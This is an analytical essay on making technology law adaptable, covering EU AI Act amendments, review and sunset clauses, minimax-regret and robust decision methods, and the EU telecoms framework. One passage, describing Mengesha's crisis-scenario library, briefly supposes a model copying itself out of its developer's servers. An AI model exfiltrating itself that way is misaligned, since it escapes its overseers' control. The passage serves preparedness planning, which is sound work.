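Delegated acts are also slower than they might seem. The Commission has to draft the act and consult on it, and once it adopts the act, Parliament and the Council have three months to object, which either can extend by another three. By comparison, the amendments of July 2026 went through the full legislative procedure in less than eight months, from the Commission's proposal on 19 November 2025 to signature on 8 July. The original Act had taken more than three years. The high-risk rules were due to start in August 2026, and that deadline seems to have mattered more for the amendments' speed than the choice of procedure.

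### What becomes of planned reviews

Environmental law has a longer record of planned revision than AI law. In *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010) looked for planned adaptation in American rules on health, safety and the environment, and found few examples. They counted a programme only if it both revised its rules when new knowledge appeared and took steps to produce that knowledge.

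One of the best examples is the system of national air quality standards. The Clean Air Act requires the Environmental Protection Agency to review its standards for six common pollutants every five years, with advice from an independent scientific committee. The agency also pays for research, some of it through the Health Effects Institute, which it funds jointly with car makers. In 1997, when the agency set its first standard for fine particles, industry attacked the two main studies behind it. The institute had independent scientists reanalyse the data, and in 2000 they largely confirmed the original findings, which answered an objection that could have stalled the standard for years.

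Even here, the agency has often missed the five-year deadline. It set a standard for lead in 1978 and didn't revise it until 2008, when it cut the limit by 90 per cent. In those thirty years, scientists had found that lead could harm children's brains at much lower exposures than they once thought. An environmental group from Missouri, where a lead smelter was polluting a small town, sued over the missed reviews, and the agency acted after a court imposed a timetable.

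The five-year clause eventually worked because it set a deadline that outsiders could sue over when it was missed. The AI Act is weaker on this point. Parliament or a member state could in principle take the Commission to court for failing to carry out a review, but an ordinary citizen or campaign group would find it very hard.

A sunset clause makes a law lapse if legislators miss the deadline to renew it. Such clauses have a mixed record of getting legislators to reconsider the law. Most American states passed general sunset laws after 1976, under which public agencies would close unless the legislature renewed them. By 1990 about a third of those states had repealed or suspended the laws, according to Kearney's *Sunset: A Survey and Analysis of the State Experience* (1990). The reviews took up a lot of legislators' time and seldom closed an important agency.

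The Patriot Act, passed weeks after the attacks of September 11, 2001, shows how expiry dates can both fail and succeed in forcing revision. Congress set sixteen of the act's surveillance powers to expire at the end of 2005, and in 2006 made fourteen of them permanent. It then renewed the others several times with little change. But in 2013 Edward Snowden revealed that the government was using one of them to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. When that power came up for renewal in 2015, supporters of surveillance couldn't wait for the anger to pass, because the power would lapse if Congress did nothing. Congress ended the bulk collection. The expiry date gave critics leverage, but only once new information had come out.

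Expiry dates also attract lobbyists. Rebecca Kysar's *Lasting Legislation* (2011), which deals largely with American tax law, argues that temporary provisions let legislators collect support from the same interest groups at every renewal. If AI safety duties had a sunset clause, a small minority able to block a bill could also end the duties by blocking their renewal, without winning a vote against them. It seems wiser to put sunset clauses on emergency powers and exemptions, where an accidental lapse does less harm, and to use enforceable reviews for basic protections.

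### Legal certainty

People plan their affairs around the law, which is hard to do when it keeps changing. *Implications of Regulating a Moving Target* (Larsson, Hildén and Söderlund, 2025) makes this objection to the AI Act. It finds that the flexibility provided by the Act's codes of practice, delegated acts, Commission decisions and standards makes the law less predictable, which weakens trust in it. An earlier draft, *Between Regulatory Fixity and Flexibility in the EU AI Act* (2024), treats predictability as a matter of degree. Old laws can be flexible too. Sweden still uses a Contracts Act from 1915, for example, because courts have been able to apply its general terms to new ways of doing business.

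The EU ran into this conflict when it postponed the Act's rules on high-risk systems. The standards companies needed were late, and so were many of the national authorities. In November 2025 the Commission proposed tying the start of the rules to its own formal decision that enough support was in place. The rules would apply six months after that decision to uses on the high-risk list and twelve months after it to certain products containing AI, as Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* explains. Without a decision, they would apply from 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively.

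This was close to a textbook if-then rule. Parliament replaced it with fixed dates "to ensure predictability and legal certainty", according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, and the final law kept them. These are the dates the Commission had proposed as the latest possible start. The EU gave up the chance of an earlier start so that companies would know the date. If the standards had been ready by the end of 2026, the conditional version could have brought in the first set of rules around mid-2027, roughly five months sooner.

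Schrepel replies that people need to be able to predict how and when the law will change, even if they can't predict what it will become. This only partly answers the objection. Suppose a company plans a model that will take 8 × 10^24 operations to train, just under the EU threshold. Halfway through training, the Commission lowers the threshold to 5 × 10^24. The company may have known for years that a review was due that month and still not have budgeted for the new duties.

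A few drafting choices would reduce the problem. The statute could set a band, say from 10^24 to 10^26, within which the regulator may move the threshold. Changes could take effect on one date each year, with twelve months' notice, and exempt models already in training. The AI Act has a similar exemption for high-risk systems. Those on the market before the new rules start must comply only if their design changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. Each of these choices slows adaptation, and the notice period would be dangerous if the change responded to an urgent threat. A separate emergency power with a short sunset clause could cover that case.

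Frequent rule changes are hardest on small companies, which often have no lawyers to track them. Schrepel recommends lighter duties and longer transition periods for these companies. He also points out that outdated rules do harm, since a company may be paying for precautions that no longer protect anyone while missing newer risks.

### Who does the revising

Like technology-neutral drafting, flexible law moves power from the legislature to the Commission and standards bodies, a shift that Larsson and colleagues call problematic.

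Under the EU's treaties, the legislature can let the Commission change only non-essential parts of a law, and it must spell out the aims, content, scope and duration of that power. In 2012 the EU's Court of Justice annulled a decision that gave border guards new powers over ships at sea, because choices of that kind belonged to the legislature. By this reasoning, the Commission can change a number or add to a list, but it probably couldn't redefine what counts as an AI system. Delegation is therefore least available when a law's central idea fails, as happened with the AI Act's reliance on intended purpose.

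Within those limits, the AI Act gives Parliament and the Council fairly close control over the Commission. The Commission's original powers to make delegated acts last five years from August 2024 and renew automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects, as the European Parliament and Council confirmed in the amending law. Either institution can also revoke the powers at any time. But the yearly review of banned and high-risk uses lasts only as long as the delegation does, so if Parliament ended the Commission's power to amend the lists, it could also end the Commission's duty to review them.

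In the United States, the limits come mainly from the courts. For forty years, judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, which let agencies stretch old laws to cover new technology. The Supreme Court ended this practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), and judges now decide for themselves what the statute means. Congress can still give an agency discretion, but it has to do so clearly. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Court upheld a broad grant of power over telephone subsidies because Congress had given the agency enough guidance on how to use it. A law that only told an agency to regulate "advanced AI" would invite years of litigation over the phrase. A law that set a compute threshold, stated its purpose, and told the agency to revise the threshold every two years would be much more likely to survive a court challenge.

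Industry capture is harder to guard against, because adaptive regulation depends on what companies know about their own models. Companies can also afford to send engineers to standards committees, and every review gives them another chance to argue for weaker rules. Excluding them would leave regulation ill-informed, so the better safeguard is to give regulators other sources as well, such as their own testing staff, outside researchers with a right of access to data, and paid places on committees for consumer groups. Schrepel would also have regulators publish the evidence and reasons for every change, so that outsiders can see whose arguments prevailed.

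Conditional rules also need a deadline. If a safety duty starts only when a standard is ready, companies that help write the standard can gain by working slowly. The Commission's November 2025 proposal addressed this with final dates, after which the duties would have applied even if the standards were not ready.

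## Choosing policies that hold up in many futures

Even a law with good arrangements for revision needs a first version, and its drafters must choose it before they know how AI will develop. They usually forecast what will happen and pick the policy that best suits the forecast, but if the forecast is badly wrong, the policy may be too.

*Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* (Marchau, Walker and colleagues, 2019) explains that most passenger forecasts for the Channel Tunnel between England and France ignored competition from low-cost airlines and price changes by ferry companies. Twenty years after the tunnel opened, it still carried fewer passengers than its planners had predicted.

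Specialists in deep uncertainty look for a robust policy, one that works acceptably well in many possible futures. Much of this approach comes from RAND, an American research organisation. In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), RAND's Lempert, Popper and Bankes applied it to problems that play out over decades. They wanted planners to spend less effort on predicting the long-term future and more on finding actions that make sense now whatever happens.

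### Regret

Lempert and colleagues compare policies by their regret, a measure they take from the statistician Leonard Savage. Regret is how much worse a policy does in a given future than the best policy for that future would have done:

regret of policy a in future s = loss of a in s − smallest loss of any policy in s.

Some futures are bad whatever the government does. For each future, subtracting the smallest loss under any available policy from a given policy's loss leaves only the damage that a different choice could have prevented.

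Suppose a government is choosing between licensing the developers of advanced AI, making them report on their models, and adding no new rule. It considers three futures, in which AI progress over the next five years is slow, steady or fast. The losses below are invented and include the harm from AI and the burden of the rule. Regrets are in brackets.

| Policy | Slow | Steady | Fast | Largest regret |
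|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing | 30 (30) | 20 (8) | 25 (0) | 30 |
| Reporting duty | 8 (8) | 12 (0) | 40 (15) | 15 |
| No new rule | 0 (0) | 25 (13) | 90 (65) | 65 |

If progress is fast, licensing has the smallest loss, 25. Having no new rule has a loss of 90, so its regret is 90 − 25 = 65. If progress is slow, having no new rule has no loss, so the regret from licensing equals its entire loss.

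Savage's minimax regret rule is to choose the policy whose largest regret is smallest. Here that is the reporting duty, whose largest regret is 15. It is the best policy only if progress is steady, but in the other futures it is still within 15 of the best.

A more cautious rule, called max-min, is to choose the policy with the least bad worst case. Licensing never loses more than 30 and the reporting duty can lose 40, so a government following max-min would choose licensing. It would then lose at least 20 in every future to avoid a somewhat larger loss in one. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), a review of the models economists use to study climate policy, finds that max-min is often too conservative. It also warns that no method for deep uncertainty gives policymakers a unique answer.

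### When the odds matter

A government that is willing to put odds on the three futures can calculate each policy's expected loss, by multiplying each loss by its probability and adding up the results. The best policy then depends on the odds:

| Odds of slow, steady and fast progress (%) | Licensing | Reporting duty | No new rule | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80, 15, 5 | 28.25 | 10.2 | 8.25 | No new rule |
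| 70, 20, 10 | 27.5 | 12 | 14 | Reporting duty |
| 20, 20, 60 | 25 | 28 | 59 | Licensing |

Policymakers don't always need to agree on the odds before choosing a policy. If the chance of steady progress stays at 20 per cent, the reporting duty has the smallest expected loss whenever the chance of fast progress is between about 7 and 52 per cent. Two ministers who put that chance at 10 and 50 per cent should therefore vote for the same law, despite their large disagreement about AI. A smaller disagreement can matter more if it crosses the edge of that range, so ministers who put the chance at 3 and 10 per cent should vote differently.

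So it often makes sense for analysts to start by calculating the odds at which the best policy changes. The parties can then argue about whether the true odds are above or below that point. Lempert and colleagues recommend a check of this kind whenever someone uses probabilities in a long-term analysis. They think probabilities are most useful late in the analysis, after the analysts have narrowed the problem to a few uncertainties that matter.

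People can also dispute the losses. If having no new rule caused a loss of 50 under fast progress, instead of 90, the reporting duty would be the better choice only if the chance of fast progress exceeded about 21 per cent. People who seem to disagree about how fast AI will improve may instead disagree about how much harm it would do, or how much that harm matters compared with the benefits.

### Robust decision making

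Real policies face far more than three possible futures. Ten uncertain quantities with three possible values each give 3^10, or 59,049, combinations. In robust decision making, a method developed at RAND, computers handle this many futures and people decide what to do about the results.

The people involved first list the policies they could adopt, the uncertainties they can't control, and the measures by which they would judge success. They also need a model, usually a computer simulation, of how these affect one another. They don't have to agree on what matters most. In a study of AI licensing, a consumer group could add the number of people harmed as a measure, and a trade body the number of new companies.

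The analysts then run each policy through hundreds to millions of futures. Lempert and colleagues would rather include some impossible futures than leave out an important one, because people can remove an implausible future later if it affects the result.

Next, the analysts use a statistical program to search the results for conditions that a policy's failures have in common. They might find that the reporting duty works badly mainly when progress is fast and companies keep their strongest models for their own use. Policymakers can then discuss that specific weakness.

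The last step is to revise the policy and test it again. Suppose the duty covers only models that companies release. In a fourth future, where the strongest models stay in-house, the loss is 100 under the duty, 60 under licensing and 110 with no new rule. The duty's largest regret rises from 15 to 40, so licensing, whose largest regret is 30, becomes the minimax choice. The drafters could then extend the duty to in-house models. If that cuts the duty's loss in the fourth future to 65 and changes little in the other futures, its largest regret falls back to 15 and it becomes the minimax choice again.

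Around 2000, RAND researchers used the method to compare carbon taxes with subsidies for low-carbon technology. Their model had thirty uncertain inputs, including how quickly companies learn about new technology from one another. They tested four options (a tax, a subsidy, both and neither) in 1,611 futures consistent with economic theory and the record of the previous fifty years. The combination of tax and subsidy was robust, whether they looked for low regret across a wide range of futures or considered only the largest regret.

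Robust policies often change as information arrives. When Lempert and colleagues tested policies for sustainable development over the twenty-first century, they found no robust fixed policy. They had more success with a "safety valve" policy, which set an environmental target but relaxed it if the cost grew too high.

The government in the worked example could likewise pass a reporting duty that turns into licensing if progress is fast. Suppose the losses from this policy are 10, 14 and 30 in the three original futures. They are slightly higher than for plain reporting if progress is slow or steady, because someone has to keep a licensing office ready, but the policy's largest regret is only 10. If officials notice the fast progress too late, the loss in that future might be 42. The largest regret would then be 17, which is worse than for plain reporting, so the switch is worth having only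 if it works on time.

### Assumption-based planning

A ministry without a simulation can use assumption-based planning, which RAND developed to help the US Army revise its plans after the Cold War. Planners start from a written plan, list the assumptions that would make it fail if they were wrong, and pick out those that could plausibly become wrong during the plan's lifetime. For each one, they look for shaping actions, which make the assumption more likely to hold, and hedging actions, which limit the damage if it doesn't. They also choose signposts, which are quantities to watch for early warning.

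A law built on a compute threshold, for example, assumes that training compute is a fair guide to danger. That assumption is vulnerable because, as Xavier (2026) points out in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, much recent progress has come from work done after the main training run and from giving models more computing time when they answer. As a shaping action, the law could also count the compute used in later rounds of training. As a hedge, it could let the regulator designate dangerous models below the threshold, as the EU AI Act does. A useful signpost would be the number of models below the threshold that match the test scores of models above it.

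A few well-informed people could probably apply the method to a draft law in a week. Its main weakness is that planners can only list assumptions they notice. Few people drafting AI law in 2021 would have written down that each system has one intended purpose, because it hardly seemed like an assumption. The method also starts from one plan, so planners may learn how to repair a licensing scheme when a reporting duty would have been better from the start.

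### Adaptive pathways

Assumption-based planning produces a list of things to watch, but planners also need to know when to act on what they see and what to do next. *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) describes a method for working this out and illustrates it with Dutch water management.

Adaptive policy pathways are based on the assumption that every policy will eventually stop working. A policy reaches its tipping point when it can no longer meet its objectives, and the date when this happens is its "sell-by date". That date varies between possible futures. A dike high enough for half a metre of sea-level rise might last until 2100 in one climate scenario and 2070 in another.

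Planners first define success in measurable terms and estimate how long each policy would keep working in a range of scenarios. They then arrange the policies in sequences, with a new policy taking over when the previous one stops working. The result looks like a metro map, where the lines are policies and the stations are points where the government can switch between them. After choosing a few preferred routes, planners decide which actions to start with, what else to do now to keep later options open, and which triggers will start the next policy.

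In the Dutch case, success meant going the next century with no floods and with a shortage of fresh water no more than once in ten years. By 2100 the sea might rise by 35 to 85 centimetres, and the population, then 16 million, might fall to 12 million or grow to 24 million. Haasnoot and colleagues estimated that existing policy for the IJsselmeer, a large lake that stores fresh water, would last about 30 years, and that modest improvements would add about ten.

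After that, the government could let the lake rise with the sea and build higher dikes around it, or keep the lake at its present level with much larger pumps. Both would prevent floods, but choosing the pumps would mean losing the option of raising the lake to store more water for droughts. Laying out the whole sequence makes it easier to notice that a decision about floods also affects the water supply in droughts. These results rest on simplified assumptions and expert judgment, so they mainly show how the method works.

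To apply the method to AI, a government would need to allow for the time it takes to change policy. Suppose a reporting duty will stop being enough once AI agents can do jobs that take a skilled person 32 weeks, and that setting up a licensing office takes 18 months. If the length of job that agents can handle doubles every six months, it will double three times while the office is being set up. The trigger for starting work on the office therefore has to be 32 ÷ 2³, or 4 weeks. If the length doubles every four months, the trigger has to be about a week and a half. A government that is unsure about the pace could begin the slow parts early, such as training examiners, and decide later whether to require licences.

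Using the harm itself as the trigger often doesn't work. Serious floods are rare, so ten years without one is weak evidence that the dikes are high enough. A year without a major AI accident is similarly weak evidence that safeguards are adequate. Signposts that track the causes of harm, such as what agents can do and how much access companies give them, should give more warning, but they will also produce more false alarms.

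AI rules seldom include triggers as specific as this. In *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025) examined four prominent frameworks: the EU AI Act, China's interim measures on generative AI, President Biden's 2023 executive order, and a voluntary American framework for managing AI risk. They found that the provisions for changing these frameworks don't specify what information should trigger a change. Kolt and colleagues don't think this is necessarily a defect, since nobody can write a rule for every contingency. That is a good reason to leave regulators some discretion, but not to omit triggers for changes that a law's drafters expect.

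### Anticipatory governance and scenarios

Anticipatory governance is broader than any of these methods. David Guston, an American political scientist, developed the idea while studying nanotechnology. He wanted societies to build a lasting capacity to imagine what a new technology might do, involve the public early, and have researchers consider social questions in the laboratory while they could still change course.

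The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, has turned the idea into a five-part framework for governments: guiding values, strategic intelligence, stakeholder engagement, agile regulation and international co-operation. *Steering AI's Future* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) applies the framework to AI. For example, it counts a monitor of AI incidents and an expert group that studies possible futures as strategic intelligence.

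Most of the framework's examples are the OECD's own projects, and it describes what these projects do without measuring whether they led to better policy. It also has no rule for choosing between policies, so a government could follow all five elements and still not know whether to license developers. But the elements might give the government better information for a regret table and a wider range of people to question the numbers.

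The most common method for this kind of anticipation is scenario planning, in which a group writes a handful of detailed stories about the future and discusses what it would do in each. In March 2025, Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, and CIGI, a Canadian think tank, co-hosted a day-long workshop on what the next generation of AI could mean for national security. CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* came out of that workshop. A workshop like this is quick, and it can get officials to take an unwelcome future seriously. But a handful of stories covers very few of the possible combinations, and participants might choose the ones they find most interesting.

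The OECD has also published scenarios for AI progress up to 2030. Xavier reports that in these scenarios progress plateaus, slows, continues or speeds up. The OECD didn't give them probabilities, and judged that the evidence couldn't rule any of them out. Rapid progress since then makes an early plateau look less likely, but progress could still slow before 2030.

Xavier built on those scenarios in April 2026 with a framework for public bodies that use AI, such as ministries, courts and regulators. The framework is meant to remain usable whether AI progress slows, continues at about its current rate, or accelerates.

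Under Xavier's framework, a benefits office that used AI to draft decisions would track what AI systems can do, including how long they can work on their own. It would classify each use by the type of risk, the sensitivity of the work, and how easily staff could reverse a mistake. It would set conditional rules in advance, such as requiring an independent review before any system closes cases without a human. The office would also use several safeguards at once, in case one failed. It would plan how jobs, training and responsibility should change, and review all these arrangements every three or six months.

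If progress slowed, the office would find little in its reviews and could mostly carry on as before. If progress accelerated, the conditional rules would take effect sooner. The design is sensible, but Xavier acknowledges that nobody has tested it. If progress were slow, the money a small agency spent on frequent reviews would also count as regret, because the reviews would rarely change anything.

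### Applications to AI policy

Researchers have rarely applied these methods to AI policy. Work published in 2025 and 2026 consists mostly of arguments for using them, general frameworks and scenario exercises. Kolt and colleagues set out principles for governing AI under deep uncertainty but don't test particular policies. *Radical Uncertainty and Artificial Intelligence policy issues for Aotearoa New Zealand* makes a similar case for adaptive policymaking in one country. An online series for AI governance researchers, *Decision-Making under Deep Uncertainty*, teaches the computational methods. No published study seems to have tested a set of real AI bills against thousands of possible futures, as analysts have done for water and climate policy.

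*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) makes one of the more concrete proposals. A public authority would keep a library of crisis scenarios, such as a model that copies itself out of its developer's servers but can't improve itself further. AI companies, cloud providers, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies would each file a plan for every scenario, stating what would make them act, what they would do, and what resources they had set aside. The authority would look for gaps and conflicts between the plans. A company might have to post a bond, which it would lose if it failed to act as promised.

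This could reveal, for example, that two companies both expect a government agency to take charge in a crisis for which the agency has no plan. But it would test how organisations respond to a crisis, which is a narrower question than which law to pass. Mengesha presents it as a tentative proposal that no trial or simulation has tested.

Such work may be scarce partly because the people who would have to pay for it gain little. Mengesha argues that robustness benefits everyone a little, while the burden falls on the companies that have to slow down or keep emergency capacity in reserve. Companies also like to keep their plans vague, because a published trigger limits their freedom later. These reasons apply less to governments, which could fund a study of a draft law at modest cost but may lack a model they trust.

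### Can anyone model society well enough?

In 1982, analysts at RAND disagreed about whether combat simulations were useful if they couldn't predict who would win. Argentina had invaded the Falkland Islands, a British fleet had set sail, and everyone knew roughly which forces would fight. Sceptics challenged the colleagues who ran the simulations to predict the outcome before the fighting started. The modellers refused, saying that their simulations gave insight rather than predictions. The sceptics questioned the value of insight from a model whose predictions nobody could trust.

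Such arguments led to the reply that a model can help people work out the consequences of assumptions, even if nobody knows which assumptions are true. A simulation might show that a plan fails whenever missiles hit more than a certain number of ships. A commander can use that result without knowing how many ships the missiles will hit.

Simulating a policy across many futures only works if the model includes roughly the right causes and effects. If a simulation of AI licensing leaves out companies moving abroad, running it more times won't fix the omission. There is also very little evidence on how much licensing would reduce AI accidents, so an elaborate model could make guesses look like findings. For now, small tables and assumption-based planning seem a better choice for most AI laws, because a legislator can see and change every guess. Larger simulations make more sense for narrower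 questions where data exist, such as how many developers a compute threshold would cover under different cost trends.

### Missing futures and extra options

The result of a robustness test can also depend on which futures the analysts include. In the worked example, adding the future with in-house models changed which policy was best. Lempert and colleagues accept that too narrow a set of futures is the method's greatest vulnerability. They address it by inviting people with different expectations to add futures, and by having the computer search for ones in which the favoured policy fails. This helps only with futures that the participants can imagine or the model can generate. A policy has to be easy to correct if other futures occur, which is a reason to combine robustness with planned revision.

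The choice also depends on which policies are compared. If someone adds a moratorium on advanced AI to the original table, with losses of 60, 45 and 5, it becomes the best policy under fast progress, and the reporting duty's regret there rises from 15 to 35. The largest regret is then 30 for licensing, 35 for reporting, 60 for the moratorium and 85 for no new rule. Licensing now has the smallest, even though the losses for licensing and reporting haven't changed, so a lobbyist who wanted licensing could get it by proposing a moratorium.

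This is a good reason not to apply minimax regret mechanically. Analysts can instead count the futures in which each policy's regret stays below an acceptable level, or check whether the result changes when they remove options nobody seriously supports.

### Does robustness favour timid policies?

In the worked example, the policy that does acceptably in every future is a compromise, but minimax regret can also favour drastic action. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) applied it to climate policy, where experts disagree about how to model the economy and the climate, and found that the robust policy was to cut emissions faster. Whether minimax regret leads to strict or lenient policies depends on which mistake would be worse. It will tend to favour strict rules if unchecked AI could do enormous damage, but it may favour lenient ones if strict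 rules could delay important medical treatments by years.

Robustness suits some decision-makers better than others. Lempert and colleagues give the example of an entrepreneur willing to risk a great deal for great wealth, who may care most about the few futures in which that is possible. A country that is far behind in AI might reason the same way and accept a policy that usually fails, but most legislatures have more to lose.

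### The case for just using probabilities

Many statisticians and economists hold the Bayesian view that a rational person can always express uncertainty as probabilities and should then minimise expected loss. On this view, a policy choice implies odds even if nobody states them, so it is better to state them. A minister who chooses the reporting duty over no new rule is acting as if the chance of fast progress were above about 7 per cent. Minimax regret also gives a one-in-a-million future as much influence as a likely one. Marchau and colleagues mention a practical argument from the debate over climate scenarios that if experts don't provide probabilities, people who know less will make up their own.

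These points are strong when one person is deciding, but a legislature has hundreds of members with different beliefs, and averaging their odds may produce a number that almost none of them accepts. In *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, Lempert (2025) argues that using several models and involving the public in the analysis can repair broken conversations between experts, decision-makers and citizens. In the worked example, members could pass the reporting duty without agreeing on whether the chance of fast progress is 10 or 50 per cent.

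Analysts can also use probabilities for some parts of a problem and leave them out of others. The 2026 climate study averaged over uncertain quantities within each model, but it didn't assign probabilities to the models themselves. A study of AI policy could similarly use probabilities for the cost of computing, which has a long record, and compare regrets across rival views of what very capable agents would do to the economy. If the same policy did well under every view, the legislature could adopt it without deciding between them. If not, members would have to argue about which view was right, but they would know how much worse a policy could do if they chose the wrong one.

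## The argument that institutions matter more than technology

Some writers think that a technology law's fate depends less on the technology than on the institutions around the law. Even a draft law tested against thousands of possible futures could fail because the next parliament rewrote it or because the office that enforced it never had enough engineers. But the claim has several versions, and evidence for one often does little to support the others.

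### Three claims about institutions

One claim is that a law lasts if it has legislative commitment, meaning that later legislatures are willing to keep to its founding principles. The best argument for this is that no parliament can bind its successors with an ordinary law. Even if a law provides carefully for its own revision, a later majority can overrule the regulator, write a number into the statute or repeal the law. Flexible laws are especially exposed because they let regulators make decisions that parliament didn't choose, some of which will be unpopular.

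Another claim is that a law lasts if the bodies that apply it have enough institutional capacity, meaning the staff, skill, information, money and legal powers to apply and update rules. When a law is worded generally, someone has to notice that a new kind of system has appeared, work out what the law requires of it, and defend that decision in court against a company with more lawyers. Review clauses also depend on someone carrying them out. The Commission's first yearly review under the AI Act, for example, came nine months late.

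The broadest claim is that institutions decide what a technology does to society. Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, who shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics with James Robinson, argue for it in *Power and Progress* (2023). They say a technology that raises output won't necessarily raise most people's incomes, even eventually. Machines transformed British textile production from the late eighteenth century, but for decades most workers' pay rose little while their hours grew longer. Pay improved later in the nineteenth century, when new industries needed more workers, and unions and a wider vote gave those workers more say. Acemoglu and Johnson think companies can build AI to replace and monitor workers or to make them more useful, and that the outcome depends on who has the power to choose.

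Matthijs Maas, a legal scholar, gives technology a larger role. In *Architectures of Global AI Governance: From Technological Change to Human Choice* (2025), he treats AI as able to change both society and international law. But he advises lawmakers to look at what a system newly lets people do, and to whom, before how it works. The outcome also depends on how countries organise their response, for example through one central body or a patchwork of treaties and clubs of countries.

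Mobile phones provide some evidence that such choices matter. European regulators imposed a single digital standard, GSM, while the American authorities let the market choose. Mobile phones spread faster in Europe, and *The European Framework for Regulating Telecommunications* (Cave, Genakos and Valletti, 2019) attributes much of this to the common standard. It also mentions other possible reasons for the slow American start, including good, cheap landlines and the custom of charging people for calls they received.

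These claims lead to different remedies. Someone who worries about commitment will try to make it hard for later legislatures to abandon a law's principles. Someone who worries about capacity will ask for a bigger budget, and a follower of Acemoglu and Johnson will want stronger unions and tougher competition law. A country could also succeed at one of these and fail at another. Its parliament might leave a law's principles alone for twenty years but cut the regulator's staff in most of those years.

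### How the telecoms framework worked

The most detailed evidence on legislative commitment comes from the EU's 2002 telecommunications framework. The EU had opened the industry fully to competition in 1998, but former state monopolies still owned the copper wires into people's homes, which most rivals needed to use. A conventional law would have ordered the owners to share their wires at a regulated price. But cable television companies were starting to offer internet access, and the Commission expected some of the old monopolies to weaken without intervention, so a duty that made sense in 2002 might discourage companies from building their own networks in 2012.

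The legislature therefore fixed only the objectives. According to Ibáñez Colomo, these were competition that benefited users, a single European market, and the protection of citizens, including a basic service for everyone. The law covered all networks, whatever their technology, and regulators were to step in only where competition would otherwise fail.

Regulators find those places through market analysis. A regulator looking at wholesale access to home internet lines, for example, first works out which services are substitutes. If many households would switch from copper to cable when copper became more expensive, the two probably belong to the same market. The regulator then applies the three-criteria test, which lets it regulate the market only if the barriers that keep new companies out are high and likely to last, competition isn't developing anyway, and competition law alone can't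 deal with the problem.

The regulator must also find that a company is dominant, or has "significant market power", meaning it can set its prices and terms without worrying much about competitors or customers. It must then choose the least intrusive remedy that would work. The Commission publishes a list of markets that it presumes meet the three criteria, but a regulator can argue for intervening in a market that isn't on the list.

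Cave and colleagues describe the five-yearly review as a strong sunset provision, because a company's duties end unless the regulator finds the company dominant again. The provision applies only to particular duties, whereas American legislatures have attached sunset clauses to whole laws. If a duty lapses, the regulator keeps its powers and can step in again when the market changes.

### Two decades of technical change

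The framework mostly worked as technology changed. The Commission's list had 18 markets in 2003, seven in 2007, four in 2014 and two in 2020. During that time cable became a serious rival to the phone network, fibre began to replace copper, and mobile internet became fast enough that it may eventually compete with fixed lines.

Fibre was a good test of the method. The Commission rejected arguments that upgraded networks should be exempt from regulation. Since customers could use fibre and copper for the same things, the duty to give rivals access carried over to fibre. Regulators had usually controlled the price of access to copper, but for fibre they often required only that the owner treat rivals as well as it treated its own retail business.

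Cave and colleagues describe a bumpier transition, in which the Commission was "dithering" between 2008 and 2010 over how to regulate fibre, and countries chose different rules. Regulators in Germany and the UK made the former monopoly sell rivals a ready-made service over its fibre, and the former monopoly then did most of the investing. Regulators in France, Portugal and Spain made it open only its ducts and poles, so that rivals could install fibre themselves, and a variety of competitors then built fibre to people's homes.

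All five countries had the same EU law and the same technology, so the comparison is fairly good evidence that a regulator's choices can matter a great deal. But five countries are a small sample, and they differed in other ways. The comparison also doesn't show that the more successful regulators had more money or staff, and they may just have made a better choice.

### How the legislature moved away from the method

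While regulators were applying the method, the legislature was removing some subjects from it and regulating them directly. The best-known example is roaming charges, which people pay for using their phones abroad. The market analysis found no dominant company, so regulators had no grounds to control the price. The Commission also opened a competition investigation and closed it without finding an infringement. In 2007 the legislature capped the charges, and in 2015 it passed a law to abolish them.

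Net neutrality followed a similar course. Under this principle, internet providers must treat all traffic alike, so a mobile operator can't sell Netflix a fast lane or block WhatsApp to protect its own services. In 2009 the legislature relied on customer information and minimum quality standards, which fitted the framework. In 2015 it banned discrimination by all providers, whether or not they had been found dominant.

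Termination rates are the fees that one telecom operator charges another for connecting a call to its customers. National regulators used to control these fees after a market analysis, but a 2018 law, the European Electronic Communications Code, required the European Commission to set a single maximum for the whole EU.

Ibáñez Colomo attributes most of this to weak commitment. Competition takes time to work, and its drawbacks often appear before its benefits. High roaming charges might have led operators to design packages for frequent travellers or to merge across borders, and many of the people who paid the charges were fairly well off. But politicians find it hard to tell voters to wait. With net neutrality, there was also a risk that impatient national parliaments would pass their own rules and split up the European market.

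The law's objectives changed too. Legislators originally expected competition to produce a single market and satisfied consumers. Later they pursued those aims directly, and in 2018 they made fast networks their top objective. Ibáñez Colomo thinks they could have done this without giving up the method. For instance, when the EU revised its roaming rules, it had to consider how to phase them out if the market changed, and the market analysis already provides for that.

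He also sees a change in beliefs about the role of the state. The framework came from people who trusted experts and wanted to intervene only where markets clearly failed. Later legislators were more willing to reshape an industry. The Digital Markets Act, the EU's law on the largest online platforms, writes duties for companies above a certain size into the statute, so nobody has to show they are necessary in each market.

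Ibáñez Colomo concludes that anyone who wants a flexible law to last should make it difficult for legislatures to abandon its approach and make them regularly consider what they would lose by doing so. But he suspects that this ambition may be contradictory, because it assumes that technology and the economy will keep changing while legislators' priorities stay the same.

### Was this really a decline?

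Ibáñez Colomo judges the framework by its founding method. Some of the departures from that method look better when judged by the framework's aims, because one aim was to lower prices for users.

Cave and colleagues also give a different explanation for the roaming rules. Suppose a German customer makes a call in Spain. The Spanish network charges the German operator 50 cents a minute, and the German operator charges the customer 80. If the German regulator caps the customer's price at 30 cents, the German operator loses 20 cents a minute. The Spanish regulator could cut the 50-cent wholesale price, but only foreigners would benefit, so no national regulator could solve the problem alone, however able it was.

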